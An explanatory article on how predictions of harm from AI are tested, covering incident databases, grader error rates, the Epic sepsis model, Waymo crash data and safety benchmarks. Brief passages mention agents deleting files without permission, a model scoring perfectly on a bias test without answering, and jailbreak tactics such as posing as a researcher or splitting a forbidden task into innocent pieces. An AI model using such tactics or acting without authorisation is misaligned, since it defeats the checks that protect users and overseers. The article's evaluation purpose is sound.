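# Testing predictions of harm from AI: evidence from deployed systems and evidence from controlled evaluation

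## What makes a prediction of harm from AI testable?

A prediction of harm from artificial intelligence (AI) is a claim that an AI system, or a kind of AI system, will leave people worse off in a particular way. Most such predictions now concern systems built on language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue a passage. Developers then train these programs further to answer questions as chatbots or to carry out tasks with software tools as "agents". Researchers, companies and governments have predicted that these systems will sway elections, damage their users' mental health, take actions that nobody authorised, and help novices make biological weapons.

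Researchers can test a prediction of harm from AI in two main ways. They can watch systems in use and record what goes wrong, or they can run a test under conditions they control. Neither gives quick answers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned review of the evidence, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems change quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly. A government that acts early may therefore lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits may leave people unprotected. Many predictions are also worded too loosely for any evidence to count against them.

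### The parts of a testable prediction

The standard definition of risk in safety engineering is the probability of harm to people together with the severity of that harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from an international guide to safety standards. It adds that before anyone can estimate the probability or the severity, someone has to specify what the system is for, how people might foreseeably misuse it, and where the system begins and ends.

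*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) provides a template sentence for reporting the result of an experiment. Researchers fill in the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change with its margin of error, the human outcome, the comparison and the period. A claim that does not fit the template usually goes further than its evidence. The guidelines cover finished trials, but the template works just as well for predictions. A testable prediction specifies the system, the people exposed to it, the outcome, a rate or size, a period, and a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the AI system.

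Take the claim "chatbots will make people dependent". It sounds like a prediction, and almost any finding would be compatible with it.

A testable prediction specifies which system it is about. A general assistant that people use for spreadsheets is a different product from a companion app that plays a friend or partner, and either may change with the next update. A more testable claim would therefore be that version N of companion app X will make people dependent. The prediction also needs to specify which people. Adults new to such apps are a better choice than current users, some of whom may have come to the app because they were already struggling.

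The outcome is harder to define. "Dependent" could mean that people can no longer write a letter unaided, or that they cannot bear to be without the chatbot. The second is emotional dependence, which Bengio and colleagues describe as intense need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, and habits of thought such as self-deception. To measure it, a researcher would choose a questionnaire that covers these features and set the score that counts as dependence.

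A testable prediction also needs a rate. Bengio and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment. That is a small share, but with some 700 million weekly users it is about a million people. Someone who predicts "many" cases could claim either number as a success. In the example, the prediction will be two extra cases per hundred people over six months.

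People without a chatbot cannot be dependent on one, so comparing users with non-users would find an effect by definition. The prediction must either use an outcome that both groups can suffer, such as loneliness, or compare the chatbot with another chatbot. With the second option, the finished prediction is that, among adults new to companion apps, six months with version N of app X will put at least two more people in every hundred over the cut-off for emotional dependence than six months with a version that does not play a friend or partner. The numbers are invented, but a study could now show the prediction to be false.

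An estimand is the quantity that a study sets out to estimate. In *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, Binette and Reiter (2024) borrowed the idea from guidelines for clinical trials and applied it to tests of AI models. They found that common test methods can be quite likely to rank models in the wrong order, even when the models differ a great deal, and argue that a well-defined estimand helps to expose this problem.

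The timing of a prediction also matters. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan proposes "prediction evaluations", in which a developer sees one set of test results and must forecast the results of another set before anyone runs those tests. A regulator might ask the developer to predict, yes or no, whether the model will succeed at each task. A developer who gets about half of them right is doing no better than chance. Chan also suggests comparing the forecasts with those of people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size. Chan is unsure that the exercise is worthwhile, since a developer could simply run more tests, and such results may be too hard for anyone to predict well. Even so, recording forecasts in advance makes it harder to revise them to fit the results.

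### From output to harm

Harm from AI usually happens in three steps. A model produces an output, a person or an agent acts on it, and harm follows. For example, a model writes a fraudulent email, a criminal sends it, and somebody pays. With chatbots, the person who acts is often the user, who may take bad advice. With agents, the second step can be very short, because the output may itself be a command that deletes a file.

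A test may cover only one of these links. If an evaluator asks a model for a fraudulent email and gets one, the test shows that the model can write such an email, but not whether criminals would use it or whether it would fool more people than the emails they already write.

A case from 2024 provides evidence for the second link but not beyond it. OpenAI (2024) reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations that were using text produced by its models, and that the campaigns did not appear to have gained meaningfully in audience as a result. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* (2024), getting material to spread remains the hardest part of such campaigns, and it is unclear whether OpenAI sees every operation that uses its tools.

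Harm requires every link in the chain to hold, so showing that one link fails is more conclusive than showing that it holds. If a model cannot produce a working recipe for a poison, no harm can come from that recipe, but if it can, the other links are still open questions. It is hard, however, to establish that a model lacks an ability. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no problem in testing does not mean the risk is low, since flaws often escape notice, particularly when testers have limited access or resources.

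### Watching and testing

Observational evidence is data on a system in ordinary use, gathered without the researcher deciding who is exposed to what. Examples include incident databases, which collect reports of harm, and company usage logs. In a controlled evaluation, the evaluator sets the inputs, the environment or which people are assigned to which condition. One kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. Another is the randomised controlled trial, which assigns people to conditions by chance so that researchers can attribute differences in outcome to the condition. An uplift trial uses this design to measure how much better people do a task with AI than with their usual tools.

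Several useful designs fall between observing deployed systems and running controlled evaluations. In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign users of a live product to different conditions. In a natural experiment, an outside event, such as a ban in one country but not in its neighbour, determines who is exposed. With replayed traffic, researchers give a new model the openings of real past conversations, so the inputs are authentic but nobody receives the answers.

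| Form of evidence | What decides who is exposed | Where the inputs come from | Links it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of ordinary use | Users' own choices | Real use | All three, if somebody records them |
| Natural experiment | An outside event | Real use | Use and harm |
| Field experiment | Chance, in a live product | Real use | All three, over a limited period |
| Randomised laboratory trial | Chance, in a study | Mostly tasks set by researchers | Output and use, sometimes harm |
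| Replayed traffic | No users are exposed | Past real use | Output |
| Benchmark | No users are exposed | Questions set by evaluators | Output |

Ordinary records are weakest at showing what would have happened without the AI. If heavy users of a chatbot are in worse health than light users, the chatbot may have harmed them, or poor health may have led them to use it more, and the records alone may look the same in both cases. Bengio and colleagues note studies suggesting that people with existing vulnerabilities tend to use AI more heavily. Randomly assigning people to use the chatbot or not deals with this problem, though usually for fewer people, over a shorter time and in a less natural setting.

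### Capability and propensity

Predictions about a model's behaviour can concern its capabilities or its propensities, which call for different tests. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks and could produce the best allocation, but regularly fails to because of a bias about age or gender.

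Capability and propensity also affect success differently. A standard model of capability puts the chance of success at σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. In this model, more ability never lowers the chance of success. Too much of a propensity, however, can be as bad as too little, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves, σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ)), and rescale the result to peak at 1. Success is then likely only when θ, which now represents the propensity, lies between the limits b₁ and b₂.

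Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 (worth $15 on average) and a 1% chance of $500 (worth $5 on average). A reckless system picks the chance of $500 and an over-cautious one picks the certain $10. Both choose wrongly even though their arithmetic is correct. When the researchers raised and lowered the tendencies of six families of language models, measures of capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did alone.

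A prediction that a model can do something needs different evidence from a prediction that it tends to do it. One clear success is enough to show that a model can explain how to culture a pathogen, so evaluators looking for a dangerous capability try as hard as they can to elicit it. A tendency, such as an agent deleting files without permission, is a rate across some stated range of circumstances, so one instance shows very little about it.

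### Four kinds of validity

Even the right sort of test can give a misleading result. Methodologists sort the ways this can happen under four kinds of validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adapts this scheme to AI from earlier work by Shadish, Cook and Campbell.

A measure has construct validity if it captures what it is meant to measure. AI benchmarks have a poor record on this. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 language-model benchmarks, which found that more than half used a contested definition of what they were meant to measure, or no definition at all. In the companion-app example, hours of use would be a bad measure of dependence, because a person can spend hours on an app and give it up without distress.

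A study has internal validity if the supposed cause really produced the observed difference. AI trials can lose this validity when people in the group without AI open a chatbot on their own phones, which makes the two groups more alike and may hide a real effect. A developer can also update the model partway through a trial, so that early and late participants use different systems.

External validity is whether a finding holds for other people, settings, tasks and versions of the system. Results from a trial of one model on one short task, with participants who use AI every day, may not hold for beginners who use the next model at work.

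Statistical conclusion validity is whether the data are sufficient to support the conclusion. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that only 16% of the benchmark papers in the same review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The problem is worse for rare harms, because a study can miss them by chance. If a harm affects 0.15% of users, a study of 1,000 people would find an average of 1.5 cases and has about a 22% chance of finding none.

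Strength on one of these does not make up for weakness on another. For example, a flawless trial gives what the guidelines call "a credible answer to the wrong question" if its outcome is badly chosen.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In an early case, the AI company OpenAI publicly described the harms it feared from its language model GPT-2 and then watched for them. It announced the model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), in February 2019. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the malicious uses that the company could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI withheld the full model and released a much smaller one, calling the decision an experiment.

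OpenAI released larger versions in stages, to give people time to study each one. In its six-month follow-up, OpenAI (2019) said that a research partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan to release the full model. It did not say how much misuse would change the plan.

In November 2019 OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model and reported what it had learned. Its partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the next largest 6.72, and a medium-sized version 6.07. Partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI had so far seen "no strong evidence" of misuse in the world, only some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing.

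The statement was reassuring but not conclusive, partly because it came out at the same time as the full model. Except among a group of partners, the months of monitoring had covered only the smaller versions, not the one OpenAI had worried about most.

OpenAI also could see little of what people were doing with GPT-2. Anyone could download the released versions and run them privately, and the text was hard to spot. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one post in a thousand came from GPT-2, it would flag about 51 posts in every thousand, only one of which GPT-2 had written. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats.

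The staged release of GPT-2 was meant to reduce misuse, so little evident misuse over nine months could mean that the fear was exaggerated or that the precaution worked. OpenAI also noted that determined actors could build similar models, in which case holding GPT-2 back may have made little difference.

OpenAI could monitor use more closely with GPT-3, the next model in the series, because from June 2020 it gave outsiders access through an online interface. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. Their purposes went well beyond the disinformation OpenAI had focused on, and included spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had capped the length of the model's output because it expected long misleading articles. A pilot study found that such caps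 had little effect on violations of its rules, and the company came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater danger.

The February 2019 list included spam and faked posts like those the 2024 influence operations tried to spread. Whether the prediction came true depends on how much of either would be enough to confirm it, and OpenAI never specified an amount.

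## What can records of deployed systems show?

Records of deployed systems can show that a harm has happened at least once. Showing how common the harm is also requires knowing how many times people used the system. To show that the AI caused the harm, researchers have to compare users with people who did not use the system, or with the same users before they started.

OpenAI had almost no records of what people did with GPT-2. Researchers now have four main sources.

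| Source | What it counts | Who reports | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident databases | Events that someone has publicly linked to AI | Journalists, and members of the public who submit their stories | The number of uses, and harms nobody wrote about |
| Analysis of chat logs | Conversations of a given kind | The developer | What the user did next |
| Misuse reports | Accounts and campaigns that the developer stopped | The developer's investigators | Misuse they did not notice |
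| Outcome records | Crashes, diagnoses, deaths | Police, hospitals, regulators | Often, whether AI was involved |

### Incident databases

American law requires airlines to report accidents to the aviation regulator, but no such general duty covers AI. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, therefore holds what its founders call "public incidents", meaning those notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover. Its editors merge multiple reports of one event into a single entry. Daniel Atherton, an editor there, told TIME that entries have increased partly because of greater media scrutiny. He added that journalists cover only some incidents and that not all of their stories reach the database.

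The number of entries therefore depends on three quantities:

entries = uses × harms per use × share of harms that somebody reports

Suppose that in one year people use chatbots 100 million times, one use in a million causes harm, and a tenth of the harms get into the database. That makes 10 entries. The next year there are 400 million uses, each half as risky, and a fifth of the harms get in, which makes 40 entries. The count has quadrupled although each use has become safer. (These numbers are invented, because nobody has the real ones.)

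Entries in the AI Incident Database are often unclear. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviewed more than 750 of them and concluded that some uncertainty about the cause, extent and severity of harm is unavoidable. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) accepts that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics and instead compares similar incidents that did and did not draw a response from the companies or governments concerned. This is a better use of a skewed sample, but sampling bias can still affect it, because press attention may determine both which incidents enter the database and which ones companies respond to.

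Researchers at the MIT AI Risk Repository, a project that catalogues risks from AI, have built a tracker on top of the database. According to MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy*, a language model reads the reports of each incident and rates the incident's severity in 13 categories, such as physical harm and financial loss, on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. The project warns that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable, and that rating single incidents cannot capture harms that build up across many events, such as the loss of jobs. An earlier page, MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, listed no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year. These low counts do not show that AI has little economic effect, because people don't file incident reports about gradual losses such as a slow decline in an illustrator's commissions.

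The severity ratings are also less reliable than a chart of them would suggest. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts independently rated 10 incidents on 10 types of harm. Their agreement scored 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models agreed with the experts' final, negotiated labels at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, though the experts' own agreement was low. The team then used the same 10 incidents to improve one model's instructions until the model met the human standard on all five of the tracker's classification schemes. The team plans to check future versions on incidents it has held back.

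The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that draws directly on the news. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, a larger one checks the rest, and the models then classify the individual articles. An incident is relabelled as a hazard if most of the articles about it describe only a hazard.

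Counts from such a pipeline can be unreliable. The OECD says in one place that it finds about 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another that it finds 30. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to show up as a separate event, so a long court case could be counted more than once. The OECD also changed its method in November 2024 and is still relabelling older entries, so it is risky to read a trend across that date.

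The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. These shares can also mislead. For example, if child safety stories rise from 10 out of 100 to 20 out of 400, their share halves even though their number doubles.

An incident database can show that a kind of harm is possible and reveal harms that nobody had predicted, but it is nearly useless for estimating how often harms occur.

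### Chat logs and misuse reports

A company that runs a chatbot knows how many conversations took place, a number the databases lack, and can estimate what fraction were of a particular kind. Because the conversations are private, the company can have a language model read a sample and write a short description of each one, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software then groups similar descriptions, and the company's researchers see only groups above a minimum size, with a count for each. The minimum size protects users but tends to hide the rarest behaviour, which is the behaviour that matters for testing some predictions.

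A conversation log does not record what happens after the conversation. If someone asks about lethal doses, the company will seldom learn whether they are a nurse, a novelist or a person in danger. Outsiders usually cannot check a company's analysis of its logs because they do not have the logs. When people run a downloadable model such as GPT-2 on their own machines, the developer has no logs of that use.

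Misuse reports come from investigators who search for hostile accounts, as OpenAI's did when they found the five influence operations of 2024. Bengio and colleagues note that companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyberattacks. They also find many documented cases of AI being used for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is. More misuse reports cannot fill that gap by themselves, because a company will probably find more misuse if it doubles its team of investigators and will find none if it never looks.

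### False alarms

The person or model that labels the conversations is a grader and will make mistakes. A grader's sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it does not flag. Specificity matters most for rare behaviour, as in the example of OpenAI's GPT-2 detector.

Suppose a model does something harmful in 10 of 100,000 outputs, and a grader has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. The grader flags 9 of the 10 harmful outputs. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 99,990 harmless ones, or about 100. The share of flags that are right is therefore

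9 / (9 + 100) ≈ 8%

Anyone who took the 109 flags at face value would overestimate the rate about elevenfold. Statisticians can correct for this with a formula:

true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Here the formula gives (0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or about 10 in 100,000, which is correct. But the false-alarm rate used in the formula must be very accurate. If a company believed its grader's false-alarm rate was 0.05% when it was actually 0.1%, it would calculate 66 harmful outputs in 100,000.

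An easier fix is to have people read the 109 flagged outputs and discard those flagged by mistake. A second automated grader would do nearly as well if its errors were independent of the first one's, but two graders built on similar models may well get the same outputs wrong. Neither fix recovers the tenth case, which the first grader missed.

False positives could inflate OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment. A grader that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would produce a rate of 0.1% even if no user showed these signs.

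### The Epic sepsis model

Hospital records showed a similar weakness in a sepsis-warning model adopted by hundreds of American hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, built the model to warn staff which inpatients were developing sepsis. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters.

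Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that Epic's documents, together with data the company had published with researchers at other health systems, gave the model an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

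*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Wong and colleagues described the study as the first independent validation of the tool. The area under the curve, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, was 0.63. MedCity News (2021) wrongly reported this as the model classifying patients correctly 63% of the time.

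Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, about 7%. At the score the hospital used to trigger an alert, the model had a sensitivity of 33%, so it caught roughly 840 of these cases and missed 1,700. Its specificity was 83%, so it also raised about 6,100 false alarms. Staff received alerts for nearly a fifth of all patients, and only 12% of those alerts were correct.

Doctors would have spotted many of the 840 without the model, so its added benefit depends on the cases they missed. It identified only 7% of the patients whose sepsis a clinician had missed.

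In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers offers an explanation for the large gap between the two sets of figures. He says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the company defined sepsis by hospitals' billing codes, which his team considered imprecise and not meaningful to patients or hospitals. This is a problem of construct validity. External validity seems to have been a problem as well, because results varied greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations with areas under the curve from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range.

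Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. Hospitals train this version on local data, using an international clinical definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 inpatient encounters at four health systems and found areas under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92. Yet it still produced a great many alerts, most of which did not reliably identify patients with sepsis. Ranking patients more accurately helps, but false alarms remain hard to avoid because so few patients have sepsis.

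The Michigan study could contradict the developer because the hospital kept records of every stay, including those with no alert and no sepsis. An incident database would have contained at most a few of the missed cases.

### The rule of three

Sometimes a record contains no harm at all. How reassuring that is depends on the number of chances there were for harm to occur. If each trial has a probability p of harm, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that the record leaves plausible, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5%:

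(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

A developer who checks 3,000 outputs and finds nothing wrong can say with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that fewer than about one in 1,000 outputs are bad. If the model produces a million outputs a day, there could still be up to about 1,000 bad ones each day.

The rule is especially demanding for driverless cars because fatal crashes are rare per mile. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate shows that the cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

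That figure assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million miles by a similar calculation. Kalra and Paddock found that estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would require crashes that killed 96 people, which would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Injuries are much more frequent, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety with respect to deaths by test-driving alone before release.

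The calculation also assumes that every mile is alike and that the car never changes. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor agrees that such assumptions are "normally wrong" but defends the calculation because, if the miles are too few even when all of them count, the claim of safety was certainly too optimistic. Assuming no change is a bigger problem for a chatbot that changes every few weeks, since a clean record for last month's version may be weak evidence that this month's is safe.

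### Driverless cars and human drivers

Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis, had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. That is just under Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles, but it does not settle the question about deaths. Their figure applies only if no deaths occur in those miles, and Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes because it says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance.

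For injuries the miles are ample.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row amounts to about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The reduction varies by type of crash, with 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

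Any comparison between Waymo's crash rate and that of human drivers depends heavily on the benchmark used for the human drivers. Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where the company operates. They include only passenger vehicles, exclude freeways, and give more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most, because crash rates differ between neighbourhoods.

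Comparisons of crash rates also have to use the same unit. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so Americans have 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 figure would make its cars look worse than they are.

Another adjustment favours Waymo. Driverless-car companies must report even minor contact to the federal regulator, while about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported to the police. Waymo's researchers raise the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the benchmark would be roughly 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and the reduction would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. The benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries have no such correction, and the differences between Waymo and human drivers on those measures are as large or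 larger.

Waymo's cars may compare well with human drivers because the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. The benchmark covers every kind of driver because nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Waymo describes a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that gives some evidence on the age of the cars. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than human-driven vehicles in general.

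Waymo has a stake in these results, but outsiders can rerun the comparison because Waymo takes its crashes from reports it must file by law, publishes the data, and uses methods that have been peer-reviewed. Few chatbot developers offer anything similar.

### Separating the effect of AI from everything else

In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Comparing driverless cars in Phoenix with human drivers in San Francisco would therefore make the cars look safer even if they drove just like people. Location is a confounder here, a factor related both to the use of the AI system and to the outcome. Researchers can adjust for a confounder if somebody has measured it. Waymo's researchers can adjust for location but not for time of day, because their figures for human mileage are annual averages.

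The effects of chatbots are harder to study because of reverse causation. For example, people may turn to chatbots because they are already lonely. Measuring loneliness before people start using a chatbot only partly solves this, since someone whose life is already getting worse may download the app and then grow lonelier for other reasons.

A natural experiment can help to separate cause from effect. In 2023, after an order from Italy's data-protection authority, OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for most of April, while people in France could go on using it. Researchers can analyse such an event with a method called difference-in-differences:

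effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

A is the average outcome in the place where the event happened, B is the average where it did not, and 1 and 2 are the periods before and after. Suppose, with invented numbers, that daily ChatGPT users in Italy scored 42 out of 100 for loneliness in March and 39 in April, while similar users in France went from 41 to 40. The Italians improved by 3 points, but the French improved by 1 without a ban, perhaps because of the spring. The estimated effect of losing ChatGPT is therefore −2 points. The subtraction removes lasting differences between Italians and French people, as well as anything that affected both countries equally.

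The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier months, and whether the method finds an "effect" on a date when nothing happened. But with only one country in each group, a strike or a school holiday in Italy that April could produce the whole difference.

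During the ban, some Italians could have reached ChatGPT through a VPN or switched to another chatbot, so the measured effect would be smaller than the effect of going without chatbots. Averaging over a whole population shrinks it further. If 5% of people use a product and it adds 2 points to their loneliness scores, the national average rises by only 0.1 points. Taking a product away also may not simply reverse the effect of introducing it, since people who have come to rely on a chatbot might feel lonelier for a few weeks and better after that.

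Outages and product changes allow the same calculation. An outage has a precise start and end, but it usually lasts hours, so it can reveal only effects that appear that quickly. A product change lasts longer, but if the developer gives everyone the new version on the same day, there is no unaffected group for comparison.

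## What can controlled experiments and evaluations show?

A controlled evaluation can show that a model is capable of something dangerous, how often it misbehaves in a chosen set of situations, or how much people's behavior changes when they have access to it. Testing a model on its own is quick and cheap. Measuring its effect on people takes longer because researchers have to recruit participants and randomly assign them to use the model or go without it. Random assignment gives researchers an unaffected comparison group, which is often missing when they study a ban or a product update.

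### Fixed benchmarks

In a safety benchmark, evaluators give a model a fixed set of prompts, often several hundred, and a grader scores the answers. The next model gets the same prompts, so benchmarks are well suited to comparing versions. When a developer calls a model safer than its predecessor, the claim means that the model did better on tests somebody built, as Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledges in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026). Anthropic says there that such a test should measure whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be.

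Trivial choices in a test can change its result. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reported that relabelling the options in a popular multiple-choice test from (A) to (1) could change a model's accuracy by about 5%. The same post describes a test for social bias on which some of the company's models got a perfect score without answering the questions.

Refusal rates, a common measure of safety, have the same weakness. A model that refuses every question about suicide scores very well but doesn't help someone in a crisis. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic now recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. A model that refuses everything scores 0% on the first measure, the best possible score, and 100% on the second, the worst.

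Test questions may also have appeared in a model's training data, so a good score may reflect only that exposure. Evaluators can reduce this problem by writing new questions, but the results are then harder to compare with those of older models.

Even a clean benchmark measures only how often a model gives bad answers to a particular set of prompts under a particular scoring rule. The results can also depend on how evaluators access the model. Anthropic advises against testing claims about a consumer chatbot through the programming interface that software developers use. The chatbot may have different instructions and extra filters.

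### Whole conversations

Most benchmarks score a single reply to a single message, but people can work up to a harmful request gradually. Business Standard describes an example from Anthropic's 2026 paper in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, and only the whole conversation reveals that the user is looking for vulnerable people to scam.

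Anthropic has a second model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point, so the failure rate depends on the length of the conversation. A model with an independent 1% chance of a bad reply at each turn will fail 1% of one-turn tests and about 10% of ten-turn tests. Comparisons between models therefore have to use conversations of the same length.

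*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) describes a study that separated the effect of a conversation from the effect of its content. Researchers gave three assistants the same user messages one at a time, combined into a single prompt, or as a five-turn conversation. Experts had decided the latest turn by which an assistant should intervene. Using this deadline is more informative than checking whether the assistant ever detected the danger, because a warning that comes after the dangerous advice is of little use.

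### Adversarial testing and the lower bound

In red-teaming, testers try to make a model do something it should not, and switch to another approach when one fails. A tester might claim to be a security researcher, split a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces, or give the model extra software tools. For dangerous capabilities, the testers are often specialists, since a layperson can't tell a working recipe for a toxin from a plausible fake.

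If testers get a model to do a task, they have established that it can. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes this as a lower bound, because the model may be able to do more. If the testers fail, the model may lack the ability, or they may not have found the right way to bring it out.

OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows in a security benchmark. These are programming errors that let an attacker write data past the end of a block of memory. A Google project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and check its work. With it, the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. The original 5% had greatly understated what the model could do, even without retraining.

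Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, conclude that evaluations cannot set upper bounds on capability. They allow an exception in principle for human misuse, because evaluators then need to find only what attackers could get a model to do, rather than everything it can do. Developers can give evaluators an advantage over attackers, such as a version of the model without safety training or the means to train it further on the dangerous task.

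That advantage disappears if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it. It is also much easier to outdo an amateur than a government. If a developer's experts try for three months and fail, it is reasonable to infer that a novice with a weekend probably can't succeed, but their failure is little evidence about what an intelligence agency could do.

The exception does not help with a model that acts harmfully on its own, because such a model might use abilities that no human has managed to bring out.

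### How much a clean result is worth

It would be going too far to say that finding nothing proves nothing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model gives harmful answers at either a high rate p₁ or a lower, acceptable rate p₀. If n independent prompts produce no harmful answers, the odds in favour of the high rate should be multiplied by

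Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

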